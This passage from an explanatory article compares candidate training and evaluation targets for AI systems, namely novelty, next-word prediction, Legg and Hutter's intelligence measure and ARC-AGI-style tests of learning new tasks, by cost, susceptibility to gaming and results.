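| Novelty | Low if behaviour is simple | Useless differences count as new | Solved mazes that defeated ordinary scoring |
| Next-word prediction | Low per word | Memorised passages, common phrases | First stage of all leading language models |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Infinite, though sampling is possible | Depends on the programming language | Sensible rankings of simple agents |
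| Learning new tasks | Under a dollar to about $19,000 on ARC-AGI | Practice on similar tasks, better software | Near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores for the best models |

Cost matters most if the trainer wants to use selection. Testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000 with the software that preserved its reasoning. At that price, scoring a thousand candidates would cost $19 million per generation. Vakde's networks would cost about $670 per generation, but each candidate would need an hour and a half to learn the puzzles. A yes/no test and next-word prediction are both far cheaper.

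Legg and Hutter's measure would be the hardest to game, since nobody could practise for every possible environment. But a trainer can only use a sample of environments, and developers can practise for those. Compression has a more practical safeguard, because counting the program's length penalises memorised answers. Most language-model training does not count that length, and relies instead on the text being much larger than the model.

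Next-word prediction has by far the best results as a first training target. It supplies a gradient for every word, and the examples already existed when researchers had enough computing power to use them. Tests of new learning take a lot of resources to score, so they are better suited to checking the finished system, which needs only a few scores. A yes/no test is easy enough to score for either use, but a network trained only on such a test would have far less to learn from.
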